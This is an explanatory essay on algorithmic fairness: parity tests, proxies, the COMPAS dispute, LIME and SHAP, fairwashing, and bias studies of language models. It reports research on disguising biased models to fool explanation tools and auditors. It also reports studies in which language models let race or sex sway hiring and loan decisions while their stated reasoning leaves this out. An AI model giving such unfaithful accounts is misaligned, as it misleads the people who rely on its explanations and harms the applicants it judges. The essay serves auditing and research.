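Suppose a bank has 1,000 majority and 1,000 minority applicants and lends to anyone who scores 360 or more. 600 majority applicants and 420 minority applicants reach that score. Another 100 majority applicants and 180 minority applicants score between 330 and 359. If the bank lowers the cut-off to 330 for minority applicants only, it approves 600 people in each group, and the ratio of the two approval rates is 1.

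Race now decides some applications. Take a minority applicant who scores 340. The bank approves her, and the average approval rate is 60%, so her race and her score have to share 40 points between them. There are two orders in which to change these inputs:

- If we first make every applicant a member of the minority, the approval rate rises by 5 points, to 65%, because 1,300 of the 2,000 score at least 330.
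- If we first set every score to 340, the bank approves only the minority half. Changing everyone's race then raises the rate from 50% to 100%.

The average of 5 and 50 is 27.5, so race gets 27.5 points and her score gets 12.5. Over all 2,000 applicants, the attribution to race averages 7 points in size. Jain and colleagues' test would find a violation of parity at a bank with identical approval rates.

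An American lender could not openly set a separate cut-off for each race, since that would be disparate treatment, but a model can do something similar less obviously. When Begley and colleagues corrected their census model to bring men and women close to parity, the new model used sex and household relationship to offset the effects of marital status and other inputs almost exactly.

Deck and colleagues criticise Jain and colleagues' approach by pointing out that a low attribution to a protected attribute is neither sufficient nor necessary for parity. Other inputs can carry the same information, and popular methods such as SHAP do not take these correlations into account. Moreover, if groups differ on average in something like credit risk, equal approval rates may require designing the model to use group membership.

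Deck and colleagues also object to the moral assumption behind unawareness. Anyone who calls a model fair because it does not use race assumes that any remaining differences between groups come from personal choices rather than injustice. Their counterexample comes from college admissions, as does the example of teachers' recommendations that Kleinberg and colleagues discuss. Applicants with money can pay for test training and retake the test, so the same result may not mean the same thing in every group.

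### Looking for proxies

Someone who reads the lender's rule might suspect that the postcode stands in for race, but confirming this requires data on race. In 2021, few explanation tools helped with this. Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson rated four of them on the COMPAS data in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (2021). All four could identify the most influential inputs, but none had a feature for examining the effect of sensitive attributes. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari's newer tool shows parity measures next to the attributions.

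According to Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, lenders' own methods usually combine human judgement with improvised statistics, and often include green, yellow and red lists of inputs. Sharma proposes a more consistent test, which splits an input into values or ranges, calculates the share of people in each who belong to a given group, and compares the highest share with a threshold.

In the postcode example, 600 of the 900 applicants who live outside the approved area (67%) belong to the second group. That group makes up half of all applicants, so learning that someone lives outside the area raises the odds that she belongs to it from 1:1 to 2:1. A 95% threshold would require multiplying the odds by 19, so the postcode would not count as a proxy. For a group that makes up only 3% of applicants, the same threshold would require multiplying the odds by about 614, which few inputs could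 do. Sharma therefore fixes the multiplier and lets the threshold vary. With a multiplier of 19, the threshold for the small group is 37%.

Each lender chooses its own multiplier. The postcode would pass under a strict enough definition of a proxy, even though it produces the entire gap in approvals. The test is designed to detect disparate treatment, not disparate impact, so a regulator shouldn't infer from a list of "green" inputs that the results are equal. The test also examines one input at a time, so it can miss inputs that reveal race only in combination. And it requires the lender to know each applicant's race or to estimate it, as American lenders often do from surnames and addresses.

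### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute about group unfairness began with an outcome audit. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It matched them with records of new arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score above 4 out of 10 as a flag for higher risk and gives these results:

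| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that a flag meant much the same thing for both races, as the last row suggests. Other critics made a similar point about calibration, which requires each score, such as a 7, to correspond to the same chance of reoffending in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated. ProPublica answered that the results look very different to defendants whom the program wrongly labels as future criminals.

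ProPublica also made a mistake in building its dataset. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the first and last rows of the table but hardly changes the middle two.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argued that nobody could test COMPAS properly while its formula was secret. ProPublica had estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age, sex and criminal record. Such an estimate can be wrong if it misrepresents how the formula uses age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gave an equation in which the score fell in a straight line as age rose, but Rudin and colleagues found that the lowest scores at each age followed a bent line. After they subtracted their estimate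 of the age effect from the scores, adding race barely improved their predictions of the remainder. They concluded that COMPAS might depend only weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

They admit that their reconstruction is a guess, because only Northpointe could check it. They also say that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, although ProPublica's published regression uses three age bands. Northpointe later called the equation in its guide an informal description. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, replied, "Is this truly an informal description? It is an equation!" They added that they could find flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because ProPublica had published its data and code.

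Publishing the formula would have settled how COMPAS used age and whether it used race directly, but it would not have changed the error rates. Rudin and colleagues showed that even a fully transparent rule can have unequal error rates. Their rule predicted a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under. It wrongly flagged Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants, and wrongly cleared white defendants about 10 points more often. Because the rule uses only age, the reason is easy to see. The Black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants. People can then argue about whether age should count, which is much harder with a secret formula.

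### Why the measures conflict

Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right about the numbers. Chouldechova showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, a system that flags people with equal precision will normally have unequal error rates. Her argument uses four quantities:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the precision, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
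- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the system flags.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the system flags.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the system correctly flags TPR × pN of them. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

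FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%, and the system's precision and true positive rate are both 0.7 in each group.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
| All flags | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

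Someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged if she belongs to the first group. The system could raise the second group's false positive rate to 30% by wrongly flagging 210 people instead of 90. But then only half of its 420 flags in that group would be correct, compared with 70% in the first. A judge who treated all flags alike would then be too harsh on the second group. In practice, the conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the system flags nobody wrongly.

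The same formula shows how much of the COMPAS gap comes from the base rates. If COMPAS had been as precise for white defendants as for Black ones, and had flagged the same share of reoffenders, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27% instead of 23%. The rate for Black defendants was 45%, so about 17 of the gap's 21 percentage points would have remained. This calculation uses ProPublica's uncorrected data.

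Disclosure cannot remove the choice between these measures, because the equation contains only outcomes and so applies equally to a secret model, a published one and a judge. Disclosure may still help people choose. For example, a description of the data would show that the base rates are calculated from arrests, so part of the difference between them may come from differences in policing.

Beliefs about the source of a gap affect which fairness measure people prefer. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-prediction systems. Participants preferred equal accuracy for two races when they didn't know how accurate a separate model for each race was. When they learned that the separate models differed in accuracy, they often thought it fairer for the combined system to preserve the difference.

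### Attributing the gap itself

There is a good reply to the problem of the zero attribution, which is to explain the gap between groups instead of individual scores. For a linear formula like the one Dana's bank uses, each input's contribution to the gap in average scores is its weight times the difference between the group averages. Suppose the bank finds these averages:

| Input | Weight | Majority average | Minority average | Contribution to the gap |
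|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£ thousands) | +4 | 41 | 31 | 40 |
| Missed payments | −30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Postcode default rate (%) | −10 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 50 |

The majority's average score is 90 points higher, and the postcode accounts for 50 of them, so a regulator would know where to start.

Begley and colleagues extend this to models of any kind by averaging over every order of the inputs, as SHAP does. The inputs' contributions add up to the difference in the groups' rates of favourable decisions. For the postcode lender, the method assigns all 30 points to the postcode. A developer can't hide the gap by suppressing one input's contribution, because the total stays the same unless the decisions change. When Begley and colleagues removed the influence of sex from their census model, the contributions of marital status and household relationship rose to make up most of the difference. *Shapley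 meets Rawls* (2026) develops a related method that divides the unfairness first among groups and then each group's share among the inputs.

These methods can reveal unfairness between groups, but only because they use data on group membership that ordinary explanations leave out. In effect, they disclose outcomes, broken down by input. They don't show whether using an input is justified. In the census model, for example, marital status contributed most to accuracy but also contributed heavily to the gap between men and women.

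Comparing the groups' attributions one input at a time is less reliable. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that each input's attributions can be distributed the same way in both groups without parity, and that parity can hold when the distributions differ. Suppose a bank gives applicants one point for a long time in the same job and one for a long time at the same address, and lends only to those with both points. In each group, half the applicants have the first point and half have the second. In the majority, the same half has both points, while in the minority nobody has both. Each input has the same distribution in both groups, and the average score is also the same, but the bank approves 50% of the majority and none of the minority. Begley and colleagues' method would detect this disparity if the bank applied it to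 the decisions instead of the scores, but it would attribute the disparity equally to the two inputs, even though neither produces a disparity on its own.

### Tracing causes

Other methods try to show how group membership leads to a decision. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) does this for single decisions, using background knowledge about which inputs are proxies for group membership. It looks for a matching explanation in the other group. For example, if an employer gives a man credit for captaining the men's football team, a woman who captained the women's team should get the same credit. The employer can't match the two roles without information that reveals the applicants' sex, so equal treatment may require using the protected attribute or its proxies.

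Causal methods divide a protected attribute's influence into direct and indirect effects. The analyst has to draw a diagram of what causes what, and Deck and colleagues warn that such diagrams rest on strong assumptions that may be false. They also cite Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann's objection that many supposed effects of being a woman are part of what it means socially to be one, so it may make no sense to imagine changing a person's sex while holding everything else constant.

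At Dana's bank, the number of points attributed to each factor depends on the diagram. Suppose minority applicants live in poorer postcodes partly because they earn less, and income explains three of the five percentage points between the groups' average default rates. Then 30 of the postcode's 50 points come from income, making income responsible for 70 of the 90 points. If instead landlords steer minority tenants into those postcodes, and people there earn less because there are fewer jobs nearby, some of income's 40 points come from housing discrimination. The bank's records could look the same in both cases, so a regulator would need evidence from outside the bank about why people live where they do.

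## Whether the explanation is true to the system

If Dana's bank replaced its formula with a thousand decision trees, it would need post-hoc explanations for its refusals. A post-hoc method usually builds a simpler copy of the model and describes the copy. The copy may produce the same refusal for Dana as the model does, but based on different factors.

### How LIME explains a decision

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, is one of the best-known methods of this kind. It needs no access to the inside of the model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, outline how it works. In Dana's case:

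1. The software makes many altered copies of her application by changing the inputs at random.
2. It runs each copy through the model and records the answer.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble her real application.
4. It fits a simple formula to the answers, normally a weighted sum of a few inputs.

The weights in the fitted formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

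Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the copy x′, π(x′) is the weight given to that copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of inputs g uses. One version of SHAP solves the same kind of problem but takes its weights from game theory, while LIME sets them by rule of thumb.

The choice of weights can change the explanation. Suppose the trees take 40 points off any applicant whose postcode has a default rate above 10%, and Dana's has a rate of 12%. If LIME counts only copies with rates between 11% and 13%, the postcode seems to have no effect, because all of them lose the same 40 points. If it compares copies at 8% and 12%, the fitted line falls by 10 points for each percentage point. Neither line shows the cut-off at 10%, so Dana would conclude from the second that a rate of 11% would gain her 10 points, when it would gain her nothing.

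When an explanation comes from a simple copy of a model, researchers often judge it by its fidelity, meaning how often the copy gives the same answer as the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because a copy that matched the model perfectly could replace it. A copy that agrees with the model 90% of the time gives a different answer from the model for one person in ten, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

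That conclusion doesn't quite follow, since the bank can check whether the copy agrees with the model about Dana. Rudin's other, more serious point is that a copy can agree with the model while using completely different inputs. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in the American data. A copy that used race instead might make nearly the same predictions, but it would wrongly attribute a black defendant's predicted arrest to his race. Rudin would call such copies summaries of a model's predictions rather than explanations.

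### Innocent explanations of biased models

An explanation can hide a model's bias if it matches the model's outputs without describing how the model produces them. In 2019 three research teams built biased models and produced explanations that made the models look unbiased.

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) used the title word to mean creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. They trained complex models on American census data and on ProPublica's Florida records, then looked for short lists of rules that mostly agreed with each model but seemed fairer. In the census data, the model's rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. One rule list agreed with 90.8% of the model's predictions but showed a gap of 5.8 points. In the Florida data, the gap between racial groups fell from 17 points to 8, but the list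 agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time, which should make an inspector suspicious.

They could also do this for one person at a time. They took 2,634 women who had received an unfavourable prediction and for whom the model showed a gap between men and women among similar people. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same prediction and showed no gap.

A copy that agrees with the original system on 90% of decisions can still hide a large gap between groups. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 majority applicants and 420 of 1,000 minority applicants, a gap of 18 points. If the copy refuses 90 majority applicants whom the bank approved, and approves 90 minority applicants whom the bank refused, it shows 510 approvals in each group and no gap. Yet it disagrees with the bank about only 180 of 2,000 people, or 9%. When the groups are equal in size, a copy can misstate the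 gap by up to twice its rate of disagreement, so one that agreed 99% of the time could hide at most 2 of the 18 points.

An explanation can correctly predict all of a model's outputs and still name the wrong inputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved this in *How do I fool you?* with a model that uses a forbidden input and an explanation that uses an acceptable one. If the two inputs always match, the explanation always predicts the model's output correctly.

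They also tested whether such explanations mislead people. They built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or commit a crime if released on bail, and asked 41 law students whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it. "Past conduct" in the table means earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the students had said a model should consider.

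| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and past conduct | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with past conduct but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the first row and the last is very large. The students' answers differed this much even though the instructions warned that the explanations described correlations, not causes. Another six participants could explore the model by asking for different explanations, such as one broken down by race, and only one of the six trusted the model.

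Slack and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on models that decided entirely by race or sex. Both methods rely on a model's outputs for invented cases, and those outputs need not match its treatment of real people. The researchers used this weakness to disguise the models by making irrelevant inputs look decisive. On the COMPAS data, LIME identified an irrelevant input as the main reason in every test case, and SHAP did so in 84%. The disguise was less effective against SHAP, and the disguised models also reproduced the original biased decisions less reliably in the SHAP tests, with 75% to 91% agreement compared with 100% in the LIME tests.

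These experiments show that a dishonest company could hide a bias in this way, but not how often companies do. The disguises also hid the bias only in the explanations. Slack and colleagues' original models had a parity ratio of zero, so anyone who compared real decisions by race or sex would have noticed the bias at once.

### Detecting misleading explanations

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that a misleading explanation built for one set of people could also justify a model's later decisions about others, and that such explanations could transfer to other models. They expected them to be hard to detect in practice and proposed measuring the risk instead, by how widely the apparent unfairness varies among all the copies that agree closely with a model. In the bank example, copies with at least 91% agreement could show anything from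 no gap to a gap of 36 points. A regulator who knew that range would give little weight to the one copy the bank had chosen.

Detection has since improved. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a way to score explanations without knowing the true reasons. (A Rashomon set is a collection of models that predict about equally well.) When the researchers repeated Slack and colleagues' experiment, correct explanations always scored higher on average than manipulated ones. The test covered only known types of manipulation, and a company might find others.

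An inspector can also check whether a copy agrees with the model much more often for one group than for another. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a large difference as a possible sign of fairwashing. It adds that any imperfect copy will show some difference, and that fairwashing cannot be completely eliminated in general.

Counterfactual explanations avoid part of the problem, because the bank can run the altered application through the model and confirm the result. But when several counterfactual explanations are true, the bank can choose one that leaves out a sensitive input, as in the letter that told Dana only about her income.

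Outcome audits also have limits. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, 2026) considers a company that may alter its model after an audit while still giving the approved answers on the fixed number of cases the auditor could check. Verma calculates lower bounds on the largest gap in approval rates that the company could introduce this way. Checking more cases shrinks this gap but does not eliminate it. Such a change is less of a risk when the auditor keeps comparing the company's actual decisions than when the auditor certifies the model once.

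### Less accurate explanations for some groups

Explanations can also mislead without any dishonesty. A simple copy of a model, used to explain it, may match the model's decisions well for most people and badly for a small group, and its average fidelity will not show this. For example, a copy that agrees with the model on 95% of 900 majority applicants and 70% of 100 minority applicants agrees with it on 92.5% of applicants overall.

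Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested whether explanations have lower fidelity, meaning they match the model's predictions less closely, for some groups than for others. They applied four explanation methods to two types of model, using data on incomes, law students, intensive-care patients and reoffending. With LIME, fidelity for the worst-served group was between 0.1 and 21.4 percentage points below the average, depending on the data and the model. The largest gap was for a neural network that predicted whether law students of five racial groups would pass the bar exam. Neither the models nor the explanation methods used race or sex as an input. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

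SHAP showed no difference between groups when it used every input. This offers limited reassurance because SHAP's values add up to the model's output by design, even when SHAP attributes that output to the wrong inputs, as in Slack and colleagues' experiment. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to fewer inputs, as people often do to make explanations readable, it also showed differences between groups.

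Balagopalan and colleagues also proved that the gap between two groups' approval rates in the copy differs from the gap in the model by the difference between the copy's average errors for the two groups. Uneven errors therefore distort how fair the model appears. In the bank example, the copy's approval rate was 9 points too low for the majority and 9 points too high for the minority, which together account for all 18 points missing from the gap. If the copy had made equal errors in the same direction for both groups, it would have shown the same gap as the model.

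Training the explanation methods to do better on difficult cases or smaller groups reduced the differences in fidelity in some datasets but did not eliminate them. The effect on decisions is less certain. In a simulation of law school admissions, larger differences in fidelity led to less accurate decisions for the sex with the less faithful explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues estimate that this could cause wrong decisions on over 200 of about 60,000 applications a year. The simulation's assumptions about how explanations affect people came from studies of a different task, and no admissions officers took part.

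In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of over 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) treat unfair explanations as a form of unfairness in itself. Beyond accuracy, they argue that people who are alike in every relevant respect should get the same kind of explanation regardless of their group. They imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their group. Both are approved, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income.

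If those explanations are accurate, the unfairness is in the model, and it will affect outcomes as soon as two such applicants are close to the cut-off. If not, the model may be treating both applicants identically. Popoola and Sheppard accept that fair explanations do not imply a fair model, and they argue that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model reasons about every group the same way. They also want all groups to be equally able to understand and act on explanations, but they found no existing measure of this.

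### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin recommends using interpretable models for important decisions, because they need no separate explanation that could misdescribe them. She calls the usual objection, that simple models predict less well, a myth, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as a person's age and number of arrests. Less accurate predictions could mean more wrongly refused loans or more crimes by people on bail.

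Her best-known example is a set of rules that a computer learned from the Florida records. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. Using more inputs also leaves more room for clerical mistakes. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

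Rudin also describes a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO required entrants to build a complex model of loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as the others. In another of Rudin's examples, a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Performance improved more when researchers could understand a model's results well enough to find and correct mistakes in the data.

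She also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. When data are limited, many different models may predict about equally well. The larger and more varied this group, called the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. This supports looking for an interpretable model but does not guarantee that one exists for a particular problem.

Rudin admits that interpretable models can be harder to build, and that companies have little reason to sell a rule anyone could copy. She suggests forbidding complex models for certain important decisions wherever an interpretable one performs as well. Under a weaker version, companies would have to report how accurate an interpretable model would be, so they would at least have to try one.

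Her examples using tabular data date from 2018 or earlier, and most come from projects she worked on. They give a bank good reason to test a simple model before buying a complex one. They provide little evidence about language models, whose stated reasoning may also not match how they produce their outputs.

An interpretable model can also be unfair. The Florida rules explicitly treat men aged 18 to 20 more harshly than women of the same age, and Amsterdam found unfairness in an interpretable model it tested on welfare applications.

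### Whether simplicity creates unfairness

A different objection is that simplicity can itself cause unfairness. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue this in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, though they are also two of the four authors who think algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. The paper defines a simple model as one that ignores some differences between applicants and gives those it groups together their average score. It assumes that group membership does not affect how well someone will do once all the relevant facts are known, but that fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the most favourable facts.

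One of their examples is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose 100 applicants with identical grades compete for 60 places. Sixty come from well-funded schools, and 40 of these wrote strong essays. The other 40 come from poorly funded schools, and 20 of them wrote strong essays. Students with strong essays later score 90 in their exams, and the rest score 60. The table compares four ways of choosing students and gives average results for those in which the college draws lots.

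| How the college chooses | Places for well-funded schools | Places for poorly funded schools | Average exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays and draws lots | 36 | 24 | 78 |
| Ignores essays and prefers well-funded schools | 60 | 0 | 80 |
| Admits strong essays from poorly funded schools, then draws lots for the rest | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| Reads every essay and admits the strong ones | 40 | 20 | 90 |

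Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under their assumptions, both problems in this example are general. For any simple rule, some more complex rule selects better applicants and also admits more of the disadvantaged group, as the third row does compared with the first. Simplifying also creates a motive to discriminate. A college that reads every essay gains nothing from knowing an applicant's school. If it stops reading essays, it has a reason to favor applicants from well-funded schools, because they score 80 on average and the others score 75.

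They connect the second result with a field experiment by Agan and Starr on American laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial differences in callbacks grew after the laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see an applicant's record guessed it from the applicant's race.

The proof does not show that complex models are generally fairer than simple ones. Reading every essay produces the best exam results, but it gives applicants from poorly funded schools fewer places than the lottery does. The rule that improves on the lottery in both respects does so by treating applicants differently depending on their school. Colleges may be free to do that, but an American lender that did the same with race would face the same legal obstacles as one that used separate cut-offs.

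The proof also compares simple rules with perfect knowledge of how well each applicant will do, which no real model has. If an interpretable model is as accurate as the best complex one available, as Rudin reports for several problems, choosing it may have few disadvantages. A regulator would still need to compare the two models' errors by group.

The college harms applicants with strong essays by ignoring the essays, and a complex model can also leave out relevant information. A model made of a thousand decision trees will overlook reliable tenants if it has no data on rent payments, just as a three-input formula without that data does. People can at least see what an interpretable model leaves out. Anyone who reads the Florida rules can see that they do not consider how serious the current charge is. COMPAS does not consider it either, and Rudin suspects that many judges who use the scores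 do not know this.

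## Language models: the reasons they state and what their internals show

Suppose Dana's bank replaces its formula with a language model. The loan officer pastes in her application, and the model writes a few paragraphs about her income, her payment record and the size of the loan, then recommends refusing it. The bank now has a readable account of every decision, at almost no extra cost.

This stated reasoning also seems more trustworthy than the post-hoc explanations that a thousand decision trees would need, because it helps to produce the answer. A language model calculates each new word from all the text so far, including its own earlier sentences. But that text also includes the application, so Dana's name or address can affect the answer without affecting the reasoning. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Biases in the Blind Spot* that a model may need its written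 reasoning to solve a problem and still use information that the reasoning leaves out.

Researchers can test whether a language model's stated reasoning leaves out the influence of an applicant's race or sex. They change only the signs of one of these attributes, and if the decision changes, they check whether the reasoning mentions that attribute.

### Identical résumés with different names

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide whether to interview job candidates. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and made copies that differed only in signals of race and sex, such as names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a one-line reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness.

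The instructions seemed to work with short prompts. In four models with public weights, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gaps in the study were about 12 points.

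All these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's page includes passages praising diversity, but the gaps were about as large when the researchers deleted those passages.

The commercial models had answered only yes or no. When the researchers asked for a sentence or two of reasoning first, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

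Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or sex in the reasoning, either by searching for keywords or by having GPT-4o review it. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had extra training in reasoning, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns changed the decision. None of the reasoning in these cases acknowledged race or sex either.

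In one pair, the model recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" because the skills from her government and military career were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because he had not worked at a modern technology company. Both explanations included the criticism that the résumé could be more polished. A single reversal might be chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt, but chance would not keep favouring the same groups. A manager who read only Baker's rejection would find a sensible assessment of his strengths and weaknesses. To see the problem, the manager would need to compare it with Williams's acceptance, which no real employer has.

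### An automated search for unmentioned factors

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance which factors to test. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for factors that change a model's decisions but rarely appear among its stated reasons. Their procedure has four main steps:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes factors that might sway a biased person, such as the applicant's sex or the tone of a letter. It does not see any decisions by the model under test.
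2. A language model rewrites applications in pairs, one version with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. Another check discards factors whose pairs differ in other ways too. It removed 42% of the candidates.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasoning. The software looks at the pairs where the decisions differ. If the reasoning cites the factor in more than 30% of them, the software drops it, because the model has largely disclosed it. (An earlier filter drops factors that the model often cites when it assesses the original applications.)
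4. McNemar's test checks whether the remaining factors push decisions in one direction more often than chance would.

Suppose the software submits 1,000 applications, each in a man's version and a woman's. In 900 cases the decision is the same for both, and the test ignores these. In 70 cases only the woman's version succeeds, and in 30 only the man's does. If sex made no difference, the split would be about 50–50. The test statistic is

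(70 − 30)² ÷ (70 + 30) = 16

Chance would produce a value at least this large about six times in 100,000. The effect is 40 cases in 1,000, or 4 percentage points.

A split of 60 to 40 would give a statistic of 4, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about 4.6% of the time. That might be convincing if sex were the only factor tested. But testing 50 factors would produce two or three such results by chance, so the procedure divides the usual 5% limit by the number of factors, which gives a limit of 0.1% for each.

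Arcuschin and colleagues applied the procedure to seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The hiring task used real résumés, while the loan and university applications were synthetic. The table shows the number of models in which the procedure found each kind of unmentioned effect.

| Task | Favoured women | Favoured ethnic minorities | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
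| Hiring | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | Spanish language skills (1 model) |
| Loans | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | Good English (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
| University admissions | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | None |

None of the unmentioned effects favoured men or the ethnic majority. They ranged from 1.5 to 6 points and averaged 3.4. A third of the 95% confidence intervals included zero, which would normally cast doubt on those results. But the intervals are probably too wide, because the method used to calculate them is meant for comparing separate groups of people, not two versions of the same application.

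A language model's stated reasoning can change to fit its decision, as it did for a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it on the grounds that the income did not fit his job and might point to fraud. When the application described him as African American, the model approved it, citing the same figure as "a strong income level". Both remarks are reasonable, and across this model's reversed loan decisions, the reasoning cited ethnicity only 1.7% of the time.

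Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mentioned demographic factors much more often than GPT-4.1's. One race-related factor came up in 67.5% of Grok's responses to the original applications and 6% of GPT-4.1's. The procedure found no unmentioned bias in Grok's admissions decisions, but this does not make them fair. Some of Grok's reasoning counted minority status as an advantage because it "adds diversity value".

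The 30% rule can also wrongly favour Grok. In loan cases, Grok's reasoning sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The software counted that as a mention, so a model could pass this test by adding such a disclaimer even when race had changed its decision. But mentions explain only part of the difference between Grok and the other models. Of 30 factors that the procedure flagged in the other six models, it dropped ten for Grok because of mentions and 17 because they had no significant effect on Grok's decisions.

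To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or penalise certain factors, either secretly or openly. The method detected 85% of the secret biases and correctly set aside all of the open ones. It can still miss any factor that the proposing model does not suggest. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions, so someone has to judge whether each one is unfair. A bank might defend a preference for clear English when hiring for some jobs, but it would have more trouble defending that preference when making loans.

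### Whether biased reasoning goes with biased answers

These studies look for omissions in the reasoning, whereas *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely bias in the reasoning correlates with bias in the answer. The researchers gave five models questions from BBQ, a collection of 58,492 questions designed to reveal stereotypes. For example, a model might be told that two people of different races went to a restaurant, which then blew up, and be asked who was responsible. The correct answer is that there is not enough information.

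A larger model, Llama 3 70B, judged whether each piece of reasoning was biased. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6, which means that bias in the reasoning accounted for less than 36% of the variation in the bias of the answers. Mistakes by the judging model would lower the correlation, so the true correlation may be higher.

The reasoning does influence the answers. Rajwal and colleagues found that inserting unbiased reasoning into the prompts made all five models' answers less biased, while biased reasoning had the opposite effect. So developers have good reason to worry about biased reasoning, though they cannot take unbiased reasoning as evidence that a decision is unbiased.

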